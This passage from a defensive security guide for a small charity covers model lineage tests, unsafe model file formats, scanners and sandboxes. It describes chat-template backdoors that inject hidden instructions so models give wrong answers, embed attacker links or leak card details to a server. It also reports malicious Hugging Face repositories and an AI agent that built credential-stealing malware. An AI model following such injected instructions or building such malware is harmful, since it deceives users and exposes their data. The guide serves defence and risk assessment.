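Here 0.465 is the average of the two proportions and 0.535 is one minus that average. If the suspect were no closer to the parent than to this control, a value this high would come up less than once in a million tries. If the closest control had agreed on 500 openings, z would be about 0.9. A value that high would come up by chance nearly one time in five, so the claim would not pass the test. Each extra control is another opportunity for a lucky result, so the researchers tighten the thresholds to keep the total risk at 5%. That 5% covers only luck in the choice of openings, not the possibility that two unrelated models are alike for some other reason, such as similar training data.

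The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. When the test had to pick the parent from all the candidates, using 3,000 openings, it found 80% to 90% of the true parents, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as the charity would, nearly all the positive results were correct.

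The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, the share of correct positive results fell to 55% among general-purpose models, and below 10% in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. If all the controls are general-purpose, any two coding models will look similar by comparison.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found another weakness in the 2025 test. Models trained for conversation normally receive text through a chat template, which adds markers, while base models receive plain text. These markers can change a model's next token even if it descends from the base model. The study compared 770 pairs of models as people normally use them, with each test set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unrelated pairs. The 2025 test found only 19.4% of the related pairs. When both models received plain text, it separated related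 from unrelated pairs very well, and did slightly better overall than the new method.

Stemma, the new method, selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the supposed parent consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A shared unusual mistake is much better evidence of descent than a shared right answer, because many models give the same right answer. Scholars use a similar idea to work out which manuscript was copied from which. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so for 10. Across all 770 pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones at the same false-alarm rate.

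Even a 1% false-match rate can be too high for some purposes. Someone who compared a model with 100 unrelated candidates would expect about one false match. Zhang and colleagues say that a score should not be the only basis for an accusation.

A user who has both models' files can compare the weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each small unit in one neural network with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The order of the units is arbitrary and training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models are unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they were, so matching positions suggest that the models are related.

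They applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

| Test | Access needed | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
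| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the parent and the controls | Poor controls; different chat templates; heavy retraining |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the suspect; the parent's scores for each possible answer | Models that handle multiple-choice questions badly |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights of both models | Someone has reordered the units; the designs differ |

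Zhu and colleagues also offer a version that handles reordered units and different designs, but it no longer gives exact probabilities. Neither answer-based test accounts for a publisher who adjusts a model to avoid detection.

The charity could use one of these tests to check whether the community member's file comes from the developer's model. The weight comparison seems the natural choice, since both sets of files are public and quantising rounds the weights without reordering them. However, the 21 models in the main experiment were fine-tuned or separately trained, so the comparison's accuracy on quantised copies is less certain. For the tests that use only answers, the charity would need either a larger computer to run the original or access to a hosted version.

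A positive result also wouldn't show the charity that the model is unchanged. These tests measure resemblances that survive fine-tuning, so a copy that someone has trained further, even to misbehave, will still pass. A negative result is more useful to the charity. A genuine quantised copy should resemble its original very closely, so a failed match can expose a false claim about which model the file comes from.

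### Training data and the Oxford rule

None of these tests reveals the training data. Zhu and colleagues even count two models as independent if they were trained on the same data, provided they started from different random weights. Knowing a model's parent helps a little, because whatever the parent's developer disclosed about its training data also applies to its descendants. Data used in any later training remains unknown unless whoever did that training discloses it.

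This is awkward for anyone who follows Oxford's checklist. If users can't answer its question about origin and training data, the instruction is "Do not proceed". Users who answer "no" to either of the other two approval questions return to an earlier step, but this question has no earlier step to return to.

A strict reading of the rule would exclude most well-known models. Of the five model families in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, only OLMo would clearly pass, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. The Technology Innovation Institute released part of the web data behind its early Falcon models. Alibaba, Meta and Mistral describe the data for Qwen, Llama and Mistral's own models only in general terms. One in five is a rough estimate, and the true share among leading models is probably lower, because the researchers considered documentation quality when choosing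 models.

There are good reasons to be strict. Oxford argues that users who don't know a model's history can't assess what it might do. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and knowing the training data helps users decide what to test. If the charity learned that a model was trained on very little text in the language half its clients speak, it would test that language first. Undisclosed data may also include personal or copyrighted material, which could cause legal trouble. And developers have little reason to document their data if customers accept models without documentation. Friedman and Leiserson similarly argue that better information in markets gives suppliers a reason to improve the quality of what they use.

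But the charity could do little with several trillion words of training text. It couldn't read them all or confirm that the developer had used nothing else, and a dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. Strictly requiring published training data would also leave the charity with few models to choose from, and perhaps none that summarises letters well enough. Switching to a hosted model wouldn't help, because the companies behind the best-known commercial chatbots don't publish their training data either.

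Oxford's text can be read leniently. Earlier in the checklist, it tells users to find out whether the training dataset is disclosed, and then to consider whether undisclosed data creates a risk of bias or of legal or ethical problems. That second step would be unnecessary if non-disclosure always ruled out using the model. On this reading, users have to know who made the model and which models it descends from, but they record missing information about the data as a risk that the organisation may accept.

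The lenient reading is more sensible for most small deployers. If nobody knows who published a model, there is no one to ask about a problem and no reputation at stake. If a known developer keeps its data secret, the charity can at least write down what it doesn't know and test the model on the languages and types of letter that matter to it. The strict reading makes more sense when the data is the main concern, for example if an organisation plans to sell the model's output and could face copyright claims.

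Under the lenient reading, the developer's own files would pass. The community member's copy would pass only if the volunteer could confirm who made it and which model it came from. Otherwise, the charity would do better to make its own quantised copy from the developer's files.

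## Code that can run when a model is loaded

After getting a file from a known source, the volunteer still has to open it, which requires the model's design as well as its weights. Some file formats supply the design as a plain description, which software on the volunteer's computer interprets. Others supply it as instructions in Python, the usual programming language for AI, which the computer runs with the same permissions as any other program the volunteer starts. Those instructions can copy documents or install a hidden program while the file is loading, before the model produces any output.

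### How opening a file can start a program

A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. Most of the instructions are simple, such as creating a list or putting a number in it. But one kind names a function and its inputs, and Python finds that function and runs it. Rebuilding complicated objects requires this, but the function can be almost any that Python can reach, including those that delete files or contact other computers. A harmful pickle file doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because running functions is part of how the format works.

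PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves models as pickles inside a compressed archive. A file whose name ends in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin` may therefore contain a pickle without the user realizing it.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two harmful models of this kind on Hugging Face. Their code detected the operating system, then opened a connection through which an attacker could control the computer. The makers had deliberately broken the pickles after the harmful step. Python runs the steps in order, so the harmful code ran before the error appeared. A user who saw loading fail might well have assumed that nothing had happened. Hugging Face's scanner also reported the error but missed the dangerous function.

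The two models had apparently been online for more than eight months. They probably did little damage, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open their archive type, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new technique. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

### What each format stores

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular AI libraries save models. Some formats contain everything the software needs to rebuild a model. Others contain only the weights, which gives an attacker less to exploit, but the user then has to get the model's design from somewhere else. If the design comes as Python code from the same unknown source, that code could contain the attack instead. Well-known designs avoid this problem because the loading software already includes the code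 for them.

| Format | What the file stores | What can run | Advice for a stranger's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including PyTorch files with `weights_only` off | Any Python object, with the steps to rebuild it | Almost any Python function, during loading | Avoid |
| PyTorch files with `weights_only` on | Still a pickle, but the loader accepts only weights and simple values | Nothing from the file, by design | Acceptable in a current version, if there is no safetensors file |
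| Keras (`.keras`) | The design as structured text, the weights, and sometimes Python code | The Python code, if the user turns safe mode off | Keep safe mode on, update Keras, and prefer a known publisher |
| Older Keras files (`.h5`) | Much the same, in an older format | The Python code; before version 3.11.3, even with safe mode on | Avoid |
| Safetensors | Weights and descriptive data | Nothing from the file, by design | First choice for use with Transformers |
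| GGUF | Weights, configuration, vocabulary and chat template | The chat template, at every message | First choice for an office computer, after a look at the template |

PyTorch has turned `weights_only` on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Users of older versions shouldn't rely on the setting, because a flaw in those versions lets a specially made file run code even when it is on.

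Safetensors and GGUF both store weights as plain data, but they treat extra data differently. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the safetensors loader refuses a file if the weights it lists don't fill the file exactly. GGUF software reads the parts that the file's header points to and ignores anything after them. Somebody can therefore add a whole program to the end of a GGUF file and the model will still load and work as before, although the program can't start by itself from there.

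The chat template in a GGUF file is a program. Software such as llama.cpp runs it in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so it can rearrange text but can't read or change the user's files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The library ran templates without the restriction, so a template could run any code on the computer. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

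### Loading modes that promise safety

Keras, another library for neural networks, is designed to store a complete model in one file that can be loaded safely. A `.keras` file describes the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The model can also include "Lambda" layers, which may contain any Python code. A setting called `safe_mode` blocks that code unless the user turns it off. Skops, a library for sharing simpler statistical models, also uses JSON. Before loading a file, it gives users a list of unfamiliar components to approve.

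Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both libraries and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that let an attacker's file run code.

- Keras looked up the names in a model's description with too few checks. A "layer" could turn out to be an ordinary Python function that starts other programs.
- Keras then restricted the names to its own modules. The researchers found functions inside those modules that a file could use to turn safe mode off.
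- With the older `.h5` files, Keras accepted the `safe_mode` setting and ignored it without any warning.
- Two flaws in Skops had the same cause: the component that the user approved could differ from the one that Skops loaded.
- When Skops created a model card for a file that wasn't a valid archive, it silently switched to a loader based on pickle.

Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 contain the fixes for all six. Many people may not have these versions, since Keras versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones at the time of the study.

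Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, initially declined to fix the `.h5` flaw and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. The Google team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." That describes Keras files fairly well, because the software has to turn their text into working Python objects, and every kind of object it allows is another thing to check. It describes safetensors files less well, because they contain nothing to turn into code.

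The researchers also surveyed people about how safe they felt when loading a shared model. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Of these, 33 worked mainly in AI and nine in cybersecurity. Participants looked at short scripts and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, without knowing that the survey was about security.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about harmful code, off | Worried about harmful code, on |
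|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

It is reasonable to feel more comfortable with these settings on, because both block some attacks. It is more worrying that only eight people still had doubts about code in Keras's safe mode, even though the same study found three ways to bypass it. Four of them were cybersecurity specialists.

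The names may explain part of the difference, since `safe_mode` implies that loading is safe, while `weights_only` describes what the loader accepts. But the survey can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the settings. Participants knew that the PyTorch option required them to get the model's code separately, which is a good reason to stay cautious. The sample was also small and recruited through social media and personal contacts.

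### Models that bring their own code

A safe file format doesn't protect the user if the model also needs Python files from the publisher. Models with a new design may need them, for example if they represent word order differently. Once the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files with the user's full permissions.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 600 online discussions that were mostly about this setting. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which keeps the code at one version but doesn't make it safer.

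The study also counted how many models come with such code. It included a repository if the publisher had tagged it as containing custom code or if it held Python files with names that the loading software looks for. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met at least one of these criteria. The number that need the code may be lower, because a model might load without it even if the repository has a file with one of those names.

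A volunteer's chance of meeting the setting is higher than 1.74%. About 64% of the repositories with custom code were for generating text, which is what the charity wants. The monthly number of new repositories with custom code peaked in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major models. Very new text models are probably the most likely to need the setting.

To look for problems in the code, the researchers first worked out which files could run during loading. Across the five hubs they studied, this left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They then ran four analysis tools on the code. The results for Hugging Face show why such numbers need care:

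| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, a routine way to check assumptions (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Patterns associated with security problems | 1,691 (4.60%) | A particular use of the NumPy library with PyTorch (42%) |
| CodeQL | Unsafe handling of data | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
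| YARA | Signatures, including those of known malware | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

A flagged weakness is code that an attacker might be able to exploit, or that merely resembles such code, whereas an attack is code written to cause harm. Nearly all the findings are weaknesses at most, and Siddiq and colleagues say that even the YARA matches are mainly traces of file formats and virtual machines. They also tried four malware and model scanners, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading.

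The study doesn't show that 7% of these repositories are dangerous or that the rest are harmless. A script can read a folder and send its contents to a server using only ordinary functions.

If a model asks for `trust_remote_code`, the volunteer should first check whether a newer version of Transformers supports the model's architecture without it. If not, another model is usually the better choice. If the charity has a strong reason to use this one, someone who knows Python should read the files, pin the revision they have read, and run the model in a sandbox.

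Leaving the setting off ought to be enough to keep a publisher's code from running. In 2026 this turned out to be untrue for diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and similar content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three serious flaws that let a repository run its own code anyway. In each case the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another:

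- The check overlooked a file with a particular name, which the loader then ran.
- The library fetched the configuration, checked it, and then made a second request for the rest of the model. A publisher could add code in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two. Pinning the revision would probably prevent this, since both requests should then return the same version.
- The check was part of the download step, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains, so anything that skipped the download also skipped the check. One example was loading a model from a copy already on the computer.

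Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, fixed all three flaws. Anyone with an older version should update, especially since Action1's *CVE-2026-44827* reports public demonstrations of how to exploit two of them. The security company Zafran, which published the research in July, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged that flaw, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't name a version that fixes it.

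### Instructions that the user never sees

A chat template can do harm without breaking out of its restricted engine. Because it assembles the text that the model reads, an altered one can add a few sentences of its own. Suppose someone has edited the template in the charity's copy:

1. A caseworker pastes in a client's letter and asks for a summary.
2. The template checks whether the message contains a certain phrase, such as "final notice".
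3. If it does, the template puts an extra instruction at the top of the text, ahead of the charity's own: leave out any payment deadline.
4. The model reads everything as one text and treats the extra instruction as if it came from the charity.
5. The caseworker sees the letter and a fluent summary, but not the instruction.

Letters without the phrase produce exactly the same text as the original template would, so the volunteer's trial letters might all come out well.

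Fogel described this attack for the security company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025). The later study by Fogel and colleagues measured how well it works on 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

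With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Altering the template or adding the trigger alone made almost no difference. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

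Models varied in how far they followed the hidden instruction. The largest Llama model got only 0.2% of the questions right, while a small Qwen model got 67.6% right. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack. The researchers suggest that models better at following instructions also follow hidden ones more reliably, though they haven't shown that this is the cause. If they are right, choosing a more capable model won't protect the charity.

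In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of cases when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment, and 67% when told to encode it. They never did so unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present. Results were similar in four programs for running models, so switching programs wouldn't help.

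The possible damage is greater when a model can act on the user's behalf. The researchers gave a web-browsing agent an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In a broader set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded between 19% and 69% of the time, depending on the model.

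These findings show what an altered template can do, but they don't measure how often people alter templates. Two of the study's four authors work for Pillar Security, which has an interest in the subject, but they have published their code so that others can repeat the tests.

Several of their altered models passed Hugging Face's security scans. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running GGUF models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. These responses are partly reasonable, since templates are supposed to add text and many organisations put their own instructions in them. But they leave the check to people like the volunteer, who may not know that the template exists.

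### Five repositories in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The report, published the next day, names five malicious GGUF repositories with a total of 2,428 downloads and attributes the repositories to two accounts.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models on 14 and 16 November, according to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, a Japanese news report. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights, but nothing used it at first. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates. The new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the hidden program.

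The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) says the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, among other things. It also says the computer was infected only if the user ran the command, not just from chatting with the model.

The delay matters for anyone who tests a model once and then accepts updates. A volunteer who tried one of these models on 20 November would have seen normal answers, and software that fetched "latest" a week later would have downloaded the new template. Pinning the revision would have kept the new template out, but the older file already contained the hidden program.

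The other account, timdedid, had three repositories that contained no program. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system message with instructions for the model to download and run a script. The target was coding agents with command-line access, so the user might not have had to do anything. Nobody has established what the script did.

This is one researcher's report, and the news coverage repeats it without independent analysis. GIGAZINE wrongly suggests that the malware would run as soon as an application loaded the new template, which contradicts Düzgün's own account. The original headline refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many people who downloaded the Mir2k models may never have seen the command, let alone run it.

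*免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that Hugging Face removed all five repositories after learning of them, and that downloads had reached 2,807 by 29 November. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a statement. The report lists technical details that can help others look for the same files, but anyone who wants to confirm the findings now needs a saved copy of the files.

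Five repositories out of more than three million is very few, and still only about one in 36,000 of the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted in April 2026. The true number could be higher, because a scan finds only the patterns it looks for and an attacker can disguise the condition in a template.

### Choosing a format and settings

The charity should look for safetensors files if it plans to make its own quantised copy, or a GGUF file if it wants a ready-made one. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone could convert it, but they should do so in a sandbox on a separate computer, because converting a pickle usually means opening it.

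The volunteer should leave `trust_remote_code` off and keep `weights_only` and `safe_mode` on. An error message or a set of instructions that asks for the opposite is a reason to stop and find out why. The loading software needs to be up to date as well, and for the flaws described above this means at least:

| Software | Minimum version |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.6 |
| Keras | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | 0.13.0 |
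| diffusers | 0.38.0 |
| llama-cpp-python | 0.2.72 |

Checking the template takes more effort. Developers usually publish the original in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, and Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows the differences. Some differences are harmless, because people fix mistakes in templates or adapt them. The main warning sign is a condition that checks for particular words in the user's message and then adds an instruction. An attacker can encode the words or scatter the condition across the template, so a volunteer who doesn't understand a passage shouldn't assume it is safe.

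If the charity uses llama.cpp, an easier solution is to download the developer's original template and load it with the `--chat-template-file` option, which makes the program use that template instead of the one inside the model file. The volunteer then doesn't need to understand the community member's version. Any program hidden after the weights would still be in the file, so nobody should run a command just because it appears in the model's output, and an agent should need a person's approval before running one.

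When developers call safetensors a safe format, they mean that software can read the weights without running code from the file. This holds only if the loader has no serious flaws, and it applies only to the weights file. A safetensors model normally comes in a folder with a chat template and sometimes Python code, and these can be as harmful as with any other format. The weights can also contain a backdoor, because training can put one there without adding any code.

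## Scanning model files and running them in a sandbox

A user can follow all the advice about formats and settings and still load a harmful file, because loading software has flaws and some useful models exist only in risky formats. A scanner checks a file for signs of harmful content, while a sandbox limits what the file can do when it runs, whether or not anyone has recognised it as harmful. If the charity opens a password-stealing model on a machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection, the model has no passwords to steal, even if every scanner missed the problem.

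### How a scanner decides

Most scanners inspect a model file without loading it. With a pickle file, they read the instructions and note which Python functions the file would call. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, compares these with a list of dangerous functions. This is quick, but it misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. It also causes false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. For example, an attacker can use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to get hold of a dangerous function, but many ordinary model files need it to reconstruct the model.

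Other tools list what is allowed and reject the rest. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loader that analyses the source code of the library that made the model. It works out which functions a genuine model from that library needs, then blocks all others while the file loads. An incomplete list causes false alarms rather than missed threats, because a harmless model that needs an unlisted function won't load.

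Antivirus programs mostly rely on signatures, which are byte patterns from malware that somebody has already studied. This makes them good at finding known malware, even in a new place, but poor at detecting new malware.

A fourth method is to load the model in an isolated environment and record the requests it makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, start a program or contact another computer. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built a tool that compares these requests with lists of expected ones, one list for each combination of framework and stage of use. To make the lists, they ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries, because models in the same framework behave very much alike. A model that loads from a local file does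 not need to contact a remote server, for example, so an attempt to contact one is suspicious.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that compares a model's behaviour with 195 harmful patterns. A single action rarely raises an alarm. For example, if a model reads a sensitive file and later sends data over the internet, the tool checks whether the amounts of data read and sent roughly match before it treats the two actions as data theft. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is slow for a scanner but fast enough for a model hub to use.

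### What the badges on a hub mean

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. Digregorio and colleagues list the antivirus program ClamAV, the malware-checking service VirusTotal, a check of the functions named in pickle files, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face shows the results beside the files.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, collected the pickle results for popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had a valid result for 8,859 files:

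| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

A user who rejected every "caution" file would lose a third of these models, including one from NVIDIA with 1.5 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues investigated one such warning, in which Hugging Face's scanner reported suspicious functions in a popular model that finds names in English text. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that made it. Few users could do this, and the charity's volunteer is not one of them.

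The "unsafe" label is no more reliable in this sample, since Qin and colleagues count all 21 files with that label as harmless. This is not a reason to ignore the label, because Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, so the flagged files that remain in a sample of popular repositories are likely to be false alarms.

Qin and colleagues also found 685 pickle-based files with no valid scan result, so a file may have no warning only because no scan has succeeded. A "safe" label means that the scanner detected nothing it flags as dangerous in the parts it can read. The label is weak evidence that the charity's GGUF file is safe, because the file contains no pickle data for a pickle scanner to check, and altered chat templates have passed Hugging Face's scans before.

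Scanners on the same hub can also disagree. After researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras in early 2025, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI. Several weeks later, other scanners on the hub still did not flag files that exploited the flaw, according to Digregorio and colleagues.

### How often scanners are wrong

The best comparison uses 336 pickle-based files that Kellas and colleagues collected, 252 harmless and 84 malicious. Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same files. The table combines the two studies. It includes two loaders, PyTorch's `weights_only` setting and PickleBall, for which a "false alarm" is a harmless model that wouldn't load.

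| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Dangerous and permitted functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and known software flaws | 82 | 91 |
| `weights_only` | A short, fixed list of permitted functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
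| ModelTracer | Trial load, with a short list of suspicious actions | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Trial run, with 195 harmful patterns | 47 | 0 |

The two loaders blocked every malicious file, but they also blocked many harmless ones. The tools that monitor a trial run raised no false alarms but appear to have missed nearly half of the malicious files.

Many of ModelShield's 37 misses are debatable, because 23 of the files did nothing harmful when run. Sixteen of those only printed a message, probably because somebody had made them to demonstrate the problem. When Digregorio and colleagues tested their own tool on the collection, they relabelled 21 such files as harmless. The tool made no mistakes under their labels, but missed 21 of 80 malicious files under the original ones. Their definition makes sense for measuring damage, but a user should still avoid a model that runs a stranger's code,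 even if the code only prints a message, since the next version could do something worse.

A scanner's results can depend heavily on how it is used. Ali and Case found that Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, caught only 2 of the 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 harmless ones, partly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives. Digregorio and colleagues, who probably used Fickling's protection during loading instead of its file analysis, reported that it missed no malicious files and flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones. A volunteer who installed Fickling because of the better result could easily get the worse one.

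Scanners also do better on old attacks. The malicious files in this collection had been public for some time, so scanner makers had been able to add rules for them. Ali and Case then examined 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelAudit caught 93% of these, Fickling 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. One of the 41 would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it.

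These percentages come from the makers of ModelShield and cover only models that ModelShield caught. The comparison therefore leaves out any models that PickleScan would have found but ModelShield missed.

Digregorio and colleagues ran a similar search on PyTorch and Keras files from repositories updated in 2025. They downloaded 88,789 files and could test 77,974, since the rest needed extra software. Their tool flagged 23 files, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it misses few malicious files, because the researchers checked only the flagged files by hand and tested loading the models but not using them afterward.

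A separate test checked whether the tool missed attacks. It used 31 demonstration attacks, most of which exploited known flaws in old versions of the software. The tool had no rules for these particular flaws, so the test approximated how it would handle a new attack. The tool caught all 31, but none of them was designed to evade it.

Qin and colleagues report the best results among tools that don't run the file. Their scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks how the file uses each function instead of relying on the function's name. It detected all 92 malicious files in their own collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Nobody else appears to have repeated this test.

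### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 on Hugging Face. A scanner that detected all five and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean repositories would raise about 3,273 false alarms, so about one alarm in 656 would be real.

In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

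p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of files that are malicious, d is the share of malicious files that the scanner detects, and f is the share of clean files that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows, since Düzgün's five are only what one scan of GGUF files found. If there were really 500 malicious repositories, about 13% of the alarms would be real. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or one in about 2,600. At that rate, the same scanner would be right about 28% of the time.

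The charity has a different problem, because it is checking one file and already knows something about it. The volunteer might suspect that one in 100 files from accounts like this one is malicious, which puts the odds at 1 to 99. This figure is invented, but anyone who chooses a stranger's file makes a similar guess anyway. On the collection of 336 files, PickleScan flagged 94% of the malicious files and 6.3% of the harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 94 / 6.3, or about 15. That raises them to 15 to 99, a 13% chance that the file is malicious.

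The alarm is still probably false, but the volunteer should choose another model, because switching takes only an hour or two and wrongly trusting the file could expose every client's medical details. Hugging Face can't reject files as readily, because it would have to remove thousands of harmless models to get rid of a few malicious ones.

If PickleScan finds nothing, the same calculation lowers the chance that the file is malicious from one in 100 to about one in 1,560. But that assumes PickleScan misses only 6% of malicious files. It missed 44% of the 41 recent ones, and at that rate the chance falls only to about one in 210. A clean scan is therefore useful, but it can't make up for not knowing who published the file.

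### A malicious model with nothing to scan

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a new Hugging Face account that was publishing fake models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises these findings. JFrog has high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the models. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

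A repository named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` held code for stealing passwords and access keys, though it appeared to contain a version of Meta's Llama. The code would run if a user turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files in the repository held the same code, and its chat template was written to break out of the restricted engine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had uploaded it and published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list.

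Five hours later the account, now under another name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. It still had Python code that would run with the same setting. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The volunteer could have spotted the second model without a scanner, since a seven-billion-parameter model with no weights is obviously incomplete. Software that loads models automatically would have run the code before detecting that the weights were missing.

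The code uploaded the data it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, using a key that the attacker had put in the code. A sandbox whose firewall blocked every site except Hugging Face would therefore have let the data through. ThreatRoundup advises organisations to let their model servers download from the hub but not upload to it. The code also looked for secrets in the settings that a container passes to its programs. Many organisations keep passwords there, and the container doesn't protect them from code running inside it.

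### A first run, step by step

Suppose the charity has decided to try the community member's GGUF file in spite of its doubts.

1. Set up a disposable machine. This can be a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one, or a spare laptop that the volunteer can wipe. Install llama.cpp from its official source and save a copy of the clean state, if the software allows it.
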